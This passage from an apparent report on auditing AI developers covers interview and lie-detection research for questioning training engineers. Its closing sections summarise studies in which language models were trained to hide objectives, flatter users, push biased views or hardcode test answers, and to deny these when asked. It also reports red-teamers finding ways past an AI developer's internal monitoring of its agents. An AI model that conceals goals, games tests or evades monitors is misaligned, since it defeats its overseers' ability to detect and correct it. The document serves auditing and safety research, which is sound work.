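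*Dissecting cardiac surgery* used video instead. Nine experts watched clips of coronary bypass operations and described the thinking involved. The researchers identified 137 separate elements, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls. That is a lot from nine people, but the count doesn't measure how much they left out.

In a demonstration, the engineer performs the task while the auditor watches. This method should be especially good at recovering routine actions, because the engineer cannot skip a step that the system requires. The auditor can also stop at a particular setting and ask why it has that value. But a demonstration shows the system as it is now, so the auditor has to ask for the version the developer used to train the model in question.

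Research on engineers is closer to an auditor's situation than research on witnesses. Gore, Banks and McDowall (2018) worked with a company that makes petroleum additives. Three psychologists taught 25 of its engineering experts to interview fellow experts with a simplified form of cognitive task analysis. The interviews brought out mental models and perceptual skills that the company had not documented. The engineers found the results convincing, but their opinion is a weaker test than the surgical study's comparison with a list of steps. The project suggests that people with technical backgrounds can learn these methods, and they would know better than a psychologist which answers to pursue.

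Much of the recent work on professionals is still about training them. Militello (2026) reviews more than 30 years of this research, including the simplified method that Gore and colleagues used, which was designed for practitioners who had not studied cognitive psychology. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes interviews with people about how they recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which were used to design simulations for nursing students. People interviewed for training projects are passing on their skills and have little to lose by being frank, whereas an engineer whose mistakes might appear in an audit report has more to lose.

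Auditors who want to compare developers also need their interviewers to work in the same way. Militello, Salwei and colleagues describe this as a practical difficulty in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, which discusses a study of 102 anaesthesiologists. Each participant worked through simulated emergencies and then explained their decisions to one of a large team of interviewers spread over several sites.

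The use of simulations is worth copying. An auditor could ask engineers to review a training configuration with a planted error, such as a grader that receives the model's reasoning. If most of them missed it, the auditor would know to put less weight on their statement that no such error had occurred.

### Shorter interviews

A full cognitive interview requires training and takes a long time. Dando, Wilcock and colleagues report in *A modified cognitive interview procedure for frontline police investigators* that non-specialist officers in England and Wales consider it too cumbersome, complex and time-consuming for their work, and that many use only part of it or use it badly. Auditors are likely to have the same trouble, since an engineer's time is expensive and the company may offer only half an hour.

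Davis, McMahon and Greenwood (2005), in *The efficacy of mnemonic components of the cognitive interview*, tested a modified cognitive interview that replaced two of the memory techniques, changing the order of events and changing perspective, with further attempts at free recall. The modified version worked as well as the full cognitive interview, and both did better than a structured interview. Further analysis suggested that leaving out the two techniques could save substantial time and still give an effective interview. An interviewer who is short of time should therefore drop these before shortening the free account. The shorter version omits a second or third search of memory, which might have produced a few more details.

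Letting respondents do part of the work alone can also save time. The self-administered interview is a booklet of instructions, open questions and neutral prompts that witnesses complete without an interviewer. Horry (2020), whose co-authors include two of the interview's developers, combined the experiments on it and found that it produces more correct details than other ways of reporting, with slightly lower accuracy. In *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, a spoken version took less time than a typed one and produced about as much correct information with similar accuracy.

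It is less clear whether giving an early account protects memory. In the experiment with spoken and typed versions, people who had completed either one gave more detailed accounts a week later than people who had completed neither. But *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview* (Bird, 2024) found that the advantage in correct details had disappeared after one to two weeks, although people who had given an early account made fewer errors than people who hadn't. Neither experiment found that the interview made people more resistant to misinformation.

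A short written form would probably appeal to auditors mainly because engineers could fill it in as soon as a training run ends. Memory for detail fades within weeks, and an audit may take place months after the run. The auditor could read the form before the interview. It would need to reach the auditor as the engineer wrote it, because a form edited by lawyers or managers would have the disadvantages of a company questionnaire.

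When time is very short, the auditor may have to use closed questions. In the College of Policing's *Witnesses own words and open questioning*, serving officers describe starting with a very open question and narrowing down using what they already know. One adds that fast-moving events may require direct closed questions. Although this advice comes from practice rather than experiments, the trade-off makes sense. Five closed questions can settle five known points in a couple of minutes, but like a checklist, they can miss anything the auditor didn't think to ask about.

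### Whether haste makes people less honest

Respondents can be short of time too. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, argued that people automatically tend to serve themselves and need time to overcome this tendency. Their participants rolled a die in private and reported the number, which determined their pay. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but honest reports from many people should average about 3.5, so a higher average suggests cheating. Some participants had to answer quickly and others had ample time. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people restrain their dishonesty when they have enough time and no private justification for lying.

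Later attempts to repeat this result failed. FORRT's *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, a record of replications, lists a 2020 paper in which Van der Cruyssen and colleagues repeated the second original experiment twice. In the first replication, which had 428 participants compared with the original's 72, time pressure did not increase cheating. The results were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as under the rival hypothesis, which is strong evidence against the original claim. The researchers had tested people in large groups, unlike the original team, so they ran the experiment again in small groups with 297 people in total, and time pressure again made no difference.

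The broader evidence is more mixed. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) combined experiments that used time pressure and other methods to make people rely on intuition. This increased lying when the victim was abstract, such as the experimenter's budget, but had no clear effect when the lie hurt a particular person. Results varied considerably between experiments, and fewer of the experiments involved a particular victim.

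These experiments give an auditor little basis for predicting how haste would affect an engineer's honesty. The harm from concealing a training error is fairly abstract, which might favour the view that haste makes people less honest, but a die roll for small stakes is a poor model of a conversation about one's own work. (Whether quick questioning can expose a lie is a separate question, which belongs with the experiments on lie detection.) A better reason to avoid rushing engineers is that haste can make their answers less accurate. An engineer with time can check the configuration file before answering, while one who must reply at once will probably rely on memory or on what the company's policy says.

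### A 30-minute interview with a training engineer

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any reward depended on the content of a model's chain of thought, and asks the engineer who set up part of the training:

"You didn't train on the chain of thought, and the graders were all reviewed before use, weren't they?"

The engineer's "Yes" might mean "Yes, that's right" or "Yes, we did train on it," and it might apply to the graders but not to the chain of thought. "You" could refer to the engineer, the team or the company, and "train on" is as ambiguous as before. The question also makes clear which answer the auditor expects. An engineer who knows about only three of the graders has no easy way to say so.

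The interview would go better if, a few days earlier, the auditor asked the engineer to spend ten minutes writing an informal list of the training runs and graders they worked on, and to have the files from the run available during the meeting. The half hour could then go as follows, though the timings are a matter of judgement and the questions are examples.

| Minutes | What the auditor asks | Purpose |
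|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | "I'd like to understand how rewards worked in this run. Please include things you only half remember, tell me when you're unsure, and don't guess." | Explains the subject and makes it acceptable not to know |
| 3–10 | "Take me from one attempt by the model to the score it received." | Free account, without interruption |
| 10–17 | "Please open the settings for this grader and show me an example of the text it received." | Demonstration of steps that the engineer may have left out |
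| 17–22 | "Tell me about a time when a grader did something you didn't expect. What did you notice first?" | Critical incident, to bring out decisions |
| 22–27 | "Did any grader in this run receive the chain of thought?" Then, separately: "Did any other check or penalty apply to it?" | Closed questions, one at a time, each followed by "How do you know?" |
| 27–30 | "Which parts of this run can't you speak for? Who or what could tell me about them?" | Limits of the engineer's knowledge, and the next place to look |

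During the free account, the engineer might say that "a judge model reads the transcript and gives it a score". The auditor should let the engineer finish, then return to this using the engineer's words: "You mentioned that a judge model reads the transcript. Tell me what's in the transcript." The engineer may realise only then that the transcript includes the reasoning. If not, the demonstration should reveal it, but only if the auditor chooses which grader to open, because the engineer might pick the tidiest one.

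The auditor still needs to ask closed questions, but late in the interview. If the engineer's free account never mentions the chain of thought, that could mean that no grader saw it or that the engineer did not think of it. The auditor needs a definite answer for the record, and "I don't know" must be an option. By then the engineer has looked at some of the files, so a "no" is better evidence than it would have been in the first minute.

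If the meeting is cut to ten minutes, the auditor should choose what to keep based on the purpose of the audit. An auditor looking for early warnings should keep a short free account and the question about an unexpected event, because these can reveal problems the auditor has not thought of. An auditor who must confirm one specific claim should keep the demonstration and the closed questions, and ask for the rest in writing.

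Afterwards, the auditor should mark each statement in the notes as something the engineer volunteered, said in reply to a question, or showed on the screen. The auditor should first check statements that came only in reply to a question, especially those about another team's work.

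## Experiments on detecting lies, omissions and evasive answers

Engineers who know the answer to an auditor's question may not want to give it. An auditor who suspects this could watch how they behave, or plan the questions so that a false answer is likely to contradict something the auditor can check. Psychologists have tested both approaches, mainly to help the police. In a typical experiment, they tell some volunteers to lie and others to tell the truth, then count how often other people can tell who is lying.

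### Judging people by their manner

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which a total of 24,483 people judged whether statements were lies or truths, without special training or equipment. Most experiments used equal numbers of each, so guessing would have given 50% correct answers. The judges averaged 54%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

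Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that an engineer is lying. Judges like these would correctly identify 47% of liars, but they would also call 39% of honest people liars. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so if they judge that the engineer is lying, the probability rises only to about 23%. If they judge that the engineer is honest, it falls to about 18%. An auditor's note that an engineer "seemed credible" is therefore very weak evidence that the engineer was honest.

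Professional experience does not seem to help people detect lies. In 19 of the studies, experts and non-experts judged the same statements, and the experts (including police officers, judges, job interviewers and auditors) were no more accurate. Participants did worst with silent video, and about equally well with a transcript, a sound recording, or video with sound. An auditor who interviews an engineer by phone is therefore probably not much less likely to spot a lie than one who does so in person.

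Some other results suggest that engineers would be hard to judge. Lies were harder to detect when speakers had time to prepare them, and staff usually know that an audit is coming. People with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying, so a truthful engineer who fears for their job could look dishonest. Hartwig and Bond, in *Why do lie-catchers fail* (2011), found a correlation of 0.59 between judging speakers deceptive and seeing them as incompetent. An engineer who explains things badly or is speaking a second language may attract suspicion for that reason alone.

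Lies may be slightly easier to detect in real cases than in the laboratory. In 2004, Mann and colleagues showed police officers recordings of real suspects, and the officers judged 65% of the statements correctly. If they were equally accurate with lies and truths, an officer's judgment that a statement was a lie would raise the probability of a lie from 20% to about 32%. But in an earlier experiment, officers did no better than chance when they watched murderers appeal to the public for help in finding the relatives they had killed.

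Training auditors to look for particular signs of lying would help if reliable signs existed. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) simulated small experiments and journals that prefer positive results, and concluded that many published estimates of how strongly behaviour reveals lying may be greatly inflated. He also found that the more often researchers had studied a sign, the weaker the evidence for it. In *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, Brennen and Magnussen (2022) write that the published record is much what one would expect if people could not use such signs at all and journals had even a slight preference for positive results.

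UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues found that a combination of signs, including a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative language, predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy. The same signs failed when she tried them on new cases.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch lies by watching the liar. In research cited by Bond and DePaulo, most people who described discovering a real lie had learned of it days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. Auditors can use these sources too, which judges in experiments cannot. Hartwig and Bond concluded that making liars and honest people behave differently is more useful than teaching interviewers what to look for.

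### Keeping the evidence back

The method with the best support is the strategic use of evidence, which requires the interviewer to know something that the respondent does not know they know. The steps are:

1. Before the interview, the interviewer lists the evidence and every innocent explanation for it.
2. The respondent gives a free account, and the interviewer does not mention the evidence.
3. The interviewer asks specific questions about matters on which the evidence bears, still without revealing it. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene, the interviewer asks whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like, and where they drove it that day.
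4. The interviewer then discloses the evidence, all at once or piece by piece, and asks the respondent to explain any conflict.

Liars who don't know what evidence the interviewer has tend to avoid the incriminating subject or deny it, while honest people usually mention the subject because they think they have nothing to hide.

In 2006, Maria Hartwig and co-authors tested the method with 82 police trainees, half of whom had received about three hours of training in it. Each trainee read a short case file and questioned one volunteer, who had either committed a mock crime or done something similar but innocent. The trained interviewers judged 85.4% of the volunteers correctly, and the untrained ones 56.1%. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, but honest volunteers did not. If a volunteer was initially thought to have a 20% chance of lying,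 a trained interviewer's verdict of "lying" would have raised that estimate to about 59%.

An earlier experiment by the same group shows why the timing matters. Volunteers had either stolen money from a briefcase in a shop or touched the briefcase for an innocent reason, so both groups left fingerprints. Observers judged 61% of the volunteers correctly if they watched interviews where the interviewer revealed the evidence at the end, compared with 42% if the interviewer revealed it at the start. Liars who heard the evidence first fitted their stories to it.

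*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz and Watson, 2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually than when they disclosed it early. Oleszkiewicz and Watson urge considerable caution about the size of some effects because small studies appeared to have distorted them. The 85% figure comes from a single experiment about a simple event, and auditors should not expect to match it. Brennen and Magnussen still consider this method by far the most promising of those that rely on human interviewers, partly because real police officers conducted the interviews in several of the studies. They warn that innocent suspects contradict the evidence too, so a contradiction justifies further investigation but doesn't prove guilt.

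An engineer who talks freely about most subjects may still conceal something about another. In the second experiment of *What to reveal and what to conceal* (2021), which had 216 participants, guilty suspects based what they disclosed on how much it would harm them. An engineer's openness about datasets and test results is therefore weak evidence that they would be open about rewards applied to the chain of thought.

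### Asking for details that somebody can check

An auditor can use the verifiability approach without holding any evidence beforehand. It assumes that liars want to sound detailed but avoid details that an investigator could check. A lying suspect might say that she was alone in her kitchen, while an honest one would be more likely to mention that she took the number 25 bus and saw a neighbour on it. The interviewer asks for an account, often after warning the respondent that somebody will check it, and counts the details that a document, a camera or another person could confirm.

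The warning seems to matter. In a 2014 experiment by Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, truth-tellers who had received it gave many more checkable details than liars, according to *The verifiability approach to deception detection* by Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, who set out to repeat the experiment. *The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso and colleagues, combined 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants and found a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, which depended partly on whether the interviewer gave the warning.

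A second meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer, 2021), estimated the difference in checkable details between truth-tellers and liars at 0.49 standard deviations. If the counts follow bell curves, the average truth-teller gives more of these details than about 69% of liars, and an auditor who used a cutoff midway between the two averages would be right about 60% of the time. The effect was smaller in experiments that gave participants an incentive to appear credible, which engineers in an audit also have.

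Brennen and Magnussen add that most of the experiments were small, that the method's inventors co-authored many of those with the largest effects, and that nobody had yet tested the method in the field. They also ask how few checkable details a person would have to give before an investigator could call them a liar, a number the experiments don't provide.

An auditor can avoid this difficulty by checking the details instead of counting them. An engineer who says "I looked at the grader's input on the first day, and I posted a sample in the review thread" has named two things the auditor can look up. If the thread contains no sample, the auditor has reason to doubt the account, whether the engineer lied or misremembered. The warning also takes little effort and is only fair to the respondent.

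### Unexpected questions and extra mental effort

*An evaluation of cognitive lie detection training* describes how liars prepare for the questions they expect. An interviewer can therefore ask about something an honest person would remember but a liar would not have rehearsed. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* describes an experiment in which interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs agreed less than honest pairs, but only on questions they had not anticipated, such as where things were in a room. Judgements based on these answers were 60–80% accurate.

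If two engineers say they reviewed a grader together, an auditor could ask each separately which example they looked at first and what they disagreed about. This is a reasonable test soon after the review, but six months later two honest engineers might well give different answers.

Other techniques try to make lying harder. An interviewer might ask for the story in reverse order or have the respondent do a second task while talking, on the theory that lying already takes effort, so the extra effort will affect liars more. Interviewers can also encourage respondents to say more, since liars prefer to keep their stories short. Brennen and Magnussen consider this last technique the most promising of these.

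Researchers disagree about how well these methods work. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) concluded from a meta-analysis that the methods raised accuracy to about 70%. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) re-examined the same data and found a much smaller advantage. They argued that the original analysis had mixed different kinds of measurement, that control groups with unusual results had inflated its estimate, and that the most favourable findings came from the least reliable data.

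Mac Giolla and Luke (2021) then looked at human observers. According to Brennen and Magnussen's summary, untrained observers in the best-controlled studies did little better than chance, while trained ones reached 75% accuracy. But the same summary lists overall accuracy of 62% for truths and 50% for lies, and Brennen and Magnussen do not explain how to reconcile these figures. If the lower figures are right, these methods are hardly better for an auditor than unaided judgement. Brennen and Magnussen also report signs of publication bias and serious design problems.

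Brennen and Magnussen's objection to the way researchers measure accuracy applies to much of this field. A judge who sees dozens of statements in one session learns what counts as a short or vague answer in that set. An auditor who interviews one engineer has no such comparison, and some engineers are just brief. Brennen and Magnussen suggest analysing only each judge's first decision, which might well lower the published accuracy figures.

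The time a person takes to answer is another possible sign of mental effort. *Lying Takes Time*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, combined 114 studies and found that people answered considerably more slowly when they lied. However, the studies mostly used computer tasks in which participants gave many very short answers, so that researchers could compare each person's lies with their truthful answers. Participants could also reduce the difference by using countermeasures. In an interview, an engineer may pause to recall a file name or to work out what a confidentiality agreement allows. Demanding instant answers would remove some of these pauses but also stop engineers from checking their answers.

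An auditor could also analyse the transcript afterwards. In criteria-based content analysis, a trained reader looks for features that supposedly mark a real memory, such as unexpected complications and admissions of having forgotten something. Brennen and Magnussen give figures for the method's results under strict and lenient standards, based on an optimistic estimate of how well it works. They also describe an experiment in which a program judged 69% of written statements correctly, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule it. That program is much older than current language models, so its score is weak evidence of what software could do now.

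The table converts the results into likelihood ratios. The last column shows how much a verdict of "lying" would change the estimate of an auditor who initially saw a 20% chance of a lie.

| Method | Liars judged to be lying | Honest people judged to be lying | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 47% | 39% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Strategic use of evidence, 2006 experiment | 86% | 15% | 5.7 | 59% |
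| Checkable details, line drawn midway | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Methods that add mental effort, lower figures | 50% | 38% | 1.3 | 25% |
| Content analysis, set to catch most lies | 95% | 75% | 1.3 | 24% |
| Content analysis, set to accuse few honest people | 9% | 1% | 9 | 69% |

A reader who applied the standard in the bottom row would miss more than 90% of lies. The strategic use of evidence is the only method in the table that correctly identifies more than 80% of liars and more than 80% of honest people, and it needs evidence from outside the interview.

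### Informants who would rather say little

Hanns Scharff, an interrogator for the German air force in the Second World War, was more concerned with getting information from prisoners than with catching them in lies. Psychologists have turned his practice into a technique in which the interviewer is friendly and does not press for answers. The interviewer begins by recounting in detail what they already know, so that the source sees little point in withholding it. They then make claims for the source to confirm or deny, instead of asking questions.

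Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Cancino Montecinos tested the Scharff technique in 2014 with 60 volunteers, who played informants with knowledge of a planned attack and were told to reveal neither too little nor too much. Volunteers interviewed with the technique gave more new information than those asked direct questions. They also underestimated how much they had revealed, while those asked direct questions overestimated it.

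Parts of this would suit an auditor, since an engineer will probably be more open with somebody friendly who has read the documents and does not need the basics explained. Other parts are a poor fit. Asking an engineer to confirm claims amounts to asking leading questions, which Loftus showed can distort memory. It also reveals what the auditor knows, so the auditor cannot hold back evidence on the same subject. The engineer may also have signed a confidentiality agreement. An intelligence officer may be pleased when a source discloses something without realising it, but an auditor who causes this could get an employee fired.

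### Leaving things out

A respondent can leave something out without saying anything false. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which all participants carried out the same mission and then reported on it. Some were told to report everything, and others to leave out one part and tell the truth about the rest. The second group gave fewer details even about the parts they reported truthfully. They were also more likely to say they had tried to keep their stories simple, and those who used this strategy tended to give less detail.

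This suggests that an omission can also affect the rest of an account. If an engineer describes data collection at length and the grading of the same run in two sentences, the auditor should ask for more about the grading. But the experiment compared the averages of two groups, and an individual engineer may also be brief because the grading was uneventful, because somebody else did it, or because experts skip steps that have become routine. Whatever the reason, the auditor can ask to see how the grading worked.

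### Dodged questions and misleading truths

Unlike a lie, an evasive answer can usually be recognised by comparing it with the question, so an auditor doesn't have to guess whether the respondent is sincere. Yet people are surprisingly bad at making this comparison. In *The Artful Dodger*, Todd Rogers and Michael Norton (2011) showed people a speaker in a debate and varied the question that came before an answer about health care. When the question was about a related subject, such as illegal drug use, many listeners did not notice that the speaker had answered a different one. They usually did notice when the question was about terrorism.

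Rogers and Norton argue that listeners miss dodges because most people listen to decide whether they like and trust the speaker, and do not check each answer for relevance. Listeners noticed more dodges when the experimenters told them to judge relevance, and when the question stayed on the screen during the answer. They also rated a speaker who fluently answered a similar question more highly than one who haltingly answered the question asked. An auditor could easily make the same mistake by trusting a polished head of safety who dodges a question over a nervous engineer who answers it.

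Evasive answers may also help auditors judge honesty if the questions are well designed. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) explains that liars usually repeat the same story across interviews, so consistency alone does not show that a story is true. In earlier research, when interviewers asked questions that made repetition difficult, liars and truth-tellers differed in their consistency and in how often they gave evasive answers. A statistical program could classify many of them correctly.

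Misleading truths are harder to notice than dodges because they can appear to answer the question. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers et al., 2017) examined paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, in two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation. It found that paltering was common and that many negotiators preferred it to an outright lie. People who paltered tended to excuse themselves on the grounds that each statement was true, but the people they misled felt deceived. An engineer who would refuse to lie to an auditor might therefore be willing to palter.

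The experiments also suggest that asking precise questions is a defence against paltering. People judged paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question than when the speaker volunteered the statement. A precise question leaves less room for a true but misleading reply, and makes such a reply more embarrassing if the truth comes out.

### Marking the answers

To apply these findings, an auditor can break each important question into parts and write them down before the interview. During the interview, a colleague keeps the written question in view and marks each part as answered, partly answered or unanswered, because the person asking the questions is usually too busy keeping the conversation going to do this well. The auditor then asks again about whatever is missing and requests the record that would confirm the answer.

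Suppose an auditor asks, "Did any grader in this run receive the chain of thought, and how do you know?" The engineer replies, "We care a lot about keeping the model's reasoning honest. The main reward model only sees the final answer, and we review all our graders before launch." The reply may be entirely true, and it sounds like a "no", but it doesn't say whether any other grader received the chain of thought or whether the review checked for that.

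| Part of the question | Mark | Next question | Record to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the main reward model receive the chain of thought? | Answered: no | "Was that so for the whole run?" | Its input settings, with the history of changes |
| Did any other grader receive it? | Unanswered | "Which other graders were there, and what text did each one get?" | The list of graders and a sample input for each |
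| How does the engineer know? | Partly answered | "Did you see the result of the review yourself?" | The review of each grader |

"I don't know" counts as an answer. When part of a question goes unanswered, it is best to repeat that part in nearly the same words, because rewording it gives the respondent a different question to answer. A neutral introduction helps, such as "I don't think I've got the part about the other graders yet." If the second reply doesn't answer the question either, the auditor should write down both replies and look for the answer in the record.

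The marks describe answers, so an auditor should not turn them into a score for honesty. An engineer may miss part of a question because it was long, because a lawyer told them to avoid the subject, or because they believe the review settles the matter. Two unanswered requests can count as bad news only if the engineer knew the answer and was free to give it. The procedure also cannot detect a complete and direct lie, which would be marked "answered" throughout, so the table includes the last column for that purpose.

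### An interview with a training log in reserve

Suppose the auditor has a log of a 20-day training run. On two days, one grader's inputs were much longer than the model's final answers, which suggests that the inputs included the chain of thought. The engineer who maintained the grader does not know that the auditor has seen the log.

The auditor begins by listing innocent explanations. The prompts might have been longer on those days, the logging code might have recorded the reasoning without passing it to the grader, or the developer might have noticed the error and discarded two days of training. For each explanation, the auditor can ask a question that doesn't mention the log.

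At the start of the interview, the auditor says that they will compare the answers with company records and that the engineer can correct anything later. This is honest, and it gives a careful engineer a reason to separate memory from guesswork. The auditor then asks for an open account: "Please tell me what this grader did, from the start of the run to the end." Specific questions follow:

- "What text did the grader receive?"
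- "Did that change at any point?"
- "Who was able to change it?"
- "Did you throw away any part of the run?"

Next, the auditor invites the engineer to check their own files and revise the account. Police interviewers have no reason to include this step, but an auditor needs it because people forget settings. The auditor shows the log only after this step and asks, "The inputs on these two days are much longer. What do you make of that?"

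If the auditor had shown the log at the start, the engineer, even an honest one, could have fitted an explanation to it. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* warns that pressing people early on to agree with the evidence often produces unreliable statements. An engineer who doesn't remember those two days might say "That must have been the longer prompts" because it seems likely, and later come to believe it.

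If the engineer described the change before seeing the log, the auditor has good reason to trust the rest of what they say about this grader. If the engineer said the input never changed, the auditor knows that the statement conflicts with the log but does not yet know why. The police experiments are a poor guide in the second case, because the mock suspects were mostly students with little to lose, and they all knew whether they had taken the money. An engineer may have far more at stake, and may also be honestly mistaken.

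An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 70% of lying engineers would contradict the log, compared with 10% of honest engineers who knew what had happened. The likelihood ratio would be 7, and a contradiction would raise the probability that an engineer was lying from 20% to about 64%. Now suppose half of the honest engineers never heard about the change, and 80% of those would contradict the log in good faith. Then 45% of all honest engineers would contradict it, the ratio would fall to about 1.6, and a contradiction would raise the probability of lying from 20% to only about 28%.

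The auditor should ask "How would you have found out about a change like this?" before deciding what the contradiction means. If the system sent the engineer an alert on both days, the engineer is less likely to have been unaware of the change. If another team could change the setting without telling anyone, the engineer probably didn't know, and the auditor has found a weakness in the company's controls.

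The log could also be wrong. Madfors, Oleszkiewicz and Jones, in *Proximity based evidence disclosure enhancing evidence reliability*, recommend training interviewers to disclose evidence in a way that also tests its reliability. The auditor could ask the engineer what each column of the log records and what might make the lengths misleading, then read the text that the grader received on one of the two days. If that text includes the reasoning, the grader received it, whether or not the engineer knew. To find out who knew, the auditor should interview the engineer's colleagues separately, before they hear about the log.

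## What direct tests of AI models find, and what they miss

An auditor who can test a model or read its logs relies less on engineers knowing the truth and being willing to tell it. But tests can miss problems too. To find out how often, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

### A model with a planted aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and co-authors gave a language model an aim that its users would not want. They trained it on made-up documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores. Further training taught it to conceal this aim.

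Four teams who knew nothing about the aim or the training then examined the model, and three of them found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Access seems to have mattered. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model messages did not. The successful teams found evidence in the training data and in the model's responses to prompts designed to make it misbehave. They also found evidence using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

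Only one team had the restricted access, so its failure may partly reflect skill or luck. The training data may also have helped more than it would in a real audit, because it included documents describing the flaws. If a model acquired a similar aim by accident, through badly designed rewards, its training data might contain no such documents. Still, another 2025 experiment, by Jordan Taylor and co-authors, suggests that access matters. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, querying the models in that experiment was not enough to identify which ones deliberately did badly on tests.

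### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models that AI agents can audit repeatedly. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code.

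The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations that demonstrated it and with documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked directly, so the researchers also trained them not to. They paired each way of teaching with a weaker and a stronger method of this training, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. The table shows some of the results.

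| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's activations, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |

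Without the second AI model, the last three techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent often neglected them. The agent never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Tools that examine the model's internals had mixed results. On the models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Trying to make models more honest did harm because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. An interviewer who presses a witness for more can also get false admissions and waste time on them.

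Goyal and colleagues found something similar with lie detectors. Deeper access did not always help a detector identify kinds of lies that were absent from its training data, although more computing power did. White-box access may be necessary for some audits, but an auditor also needs to know how to use it. Marks's successful teams had people to interpret what they saw, and a current frontier model would probably do better than Haiku 4.5.

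### Finding the right suspicion

The agent often had good evidence but failed to understand it. When it audited the model that cheats on programming problems, one tool identified internal features related to competitive programming. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and did not test for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one.

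An engineer might tell the auditor, "We had trouble with it writing test answers into the code." The auditor could then test for this with a few impossible programming problems, without having to trust the engineer. Asking about known problems like this is much more useful than asking whether the model has any hidden behaviours, which the engineer may not know.

The results also give a rough idea of how much a failed search should lower an auditor's suspicion. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and can recognise and dismiss any false lead. If the search would find a real behaviour 58% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 10%. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, a failed search would lower the probability only to about 16%.

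In the invented example used earlier, where staff would deny a real event 40% of the time, one denial lowered the same 20% probability to about 9%. So finding nothing with the best of these tools might be about as informative as that denial. If the two were independent, together they would lower the probability to about 4%. A denial and a test are more likely to be independent than the denials of two engineers who read the same memo, though both the staff and the test could miss a very subtle behaviour.

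Repeating the same test may add little. With chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one version of that model. With other tools, it found this scepticism in up to 15 of 16 runs, so an auditor who has found nothing should try another method before repeating the same test.

Success rates in real audits may be lower than these. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by a small amount of extra training may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually throughout training. Their main results also come from a single base model, and the agent had ten guesses, which made success easier.

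### Weaknesses that staff had not noticed

Auditors can also test the systems around a model. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this test identified several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and they call it the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems. In October 2026, METR announced a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had also spent three weeks testing the internal monitoring.

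Even honest staff at either company could not have given an auditor a complete list. This is the clearest advantage of testing over interviews, and it applies wherever somebody may be trying to get around a safeguard, because designers describing a safeguard tend to miss the same ways around it that they missed when building it.

It is harder to say how many weaknesses remained after the tests. The assessment at Anthropic had one tester and covered only some of the monitoring. An auditor could learn more by having two people test separately. If both found mostly the same weaknesses, then few of the kind they could find would probably remain.

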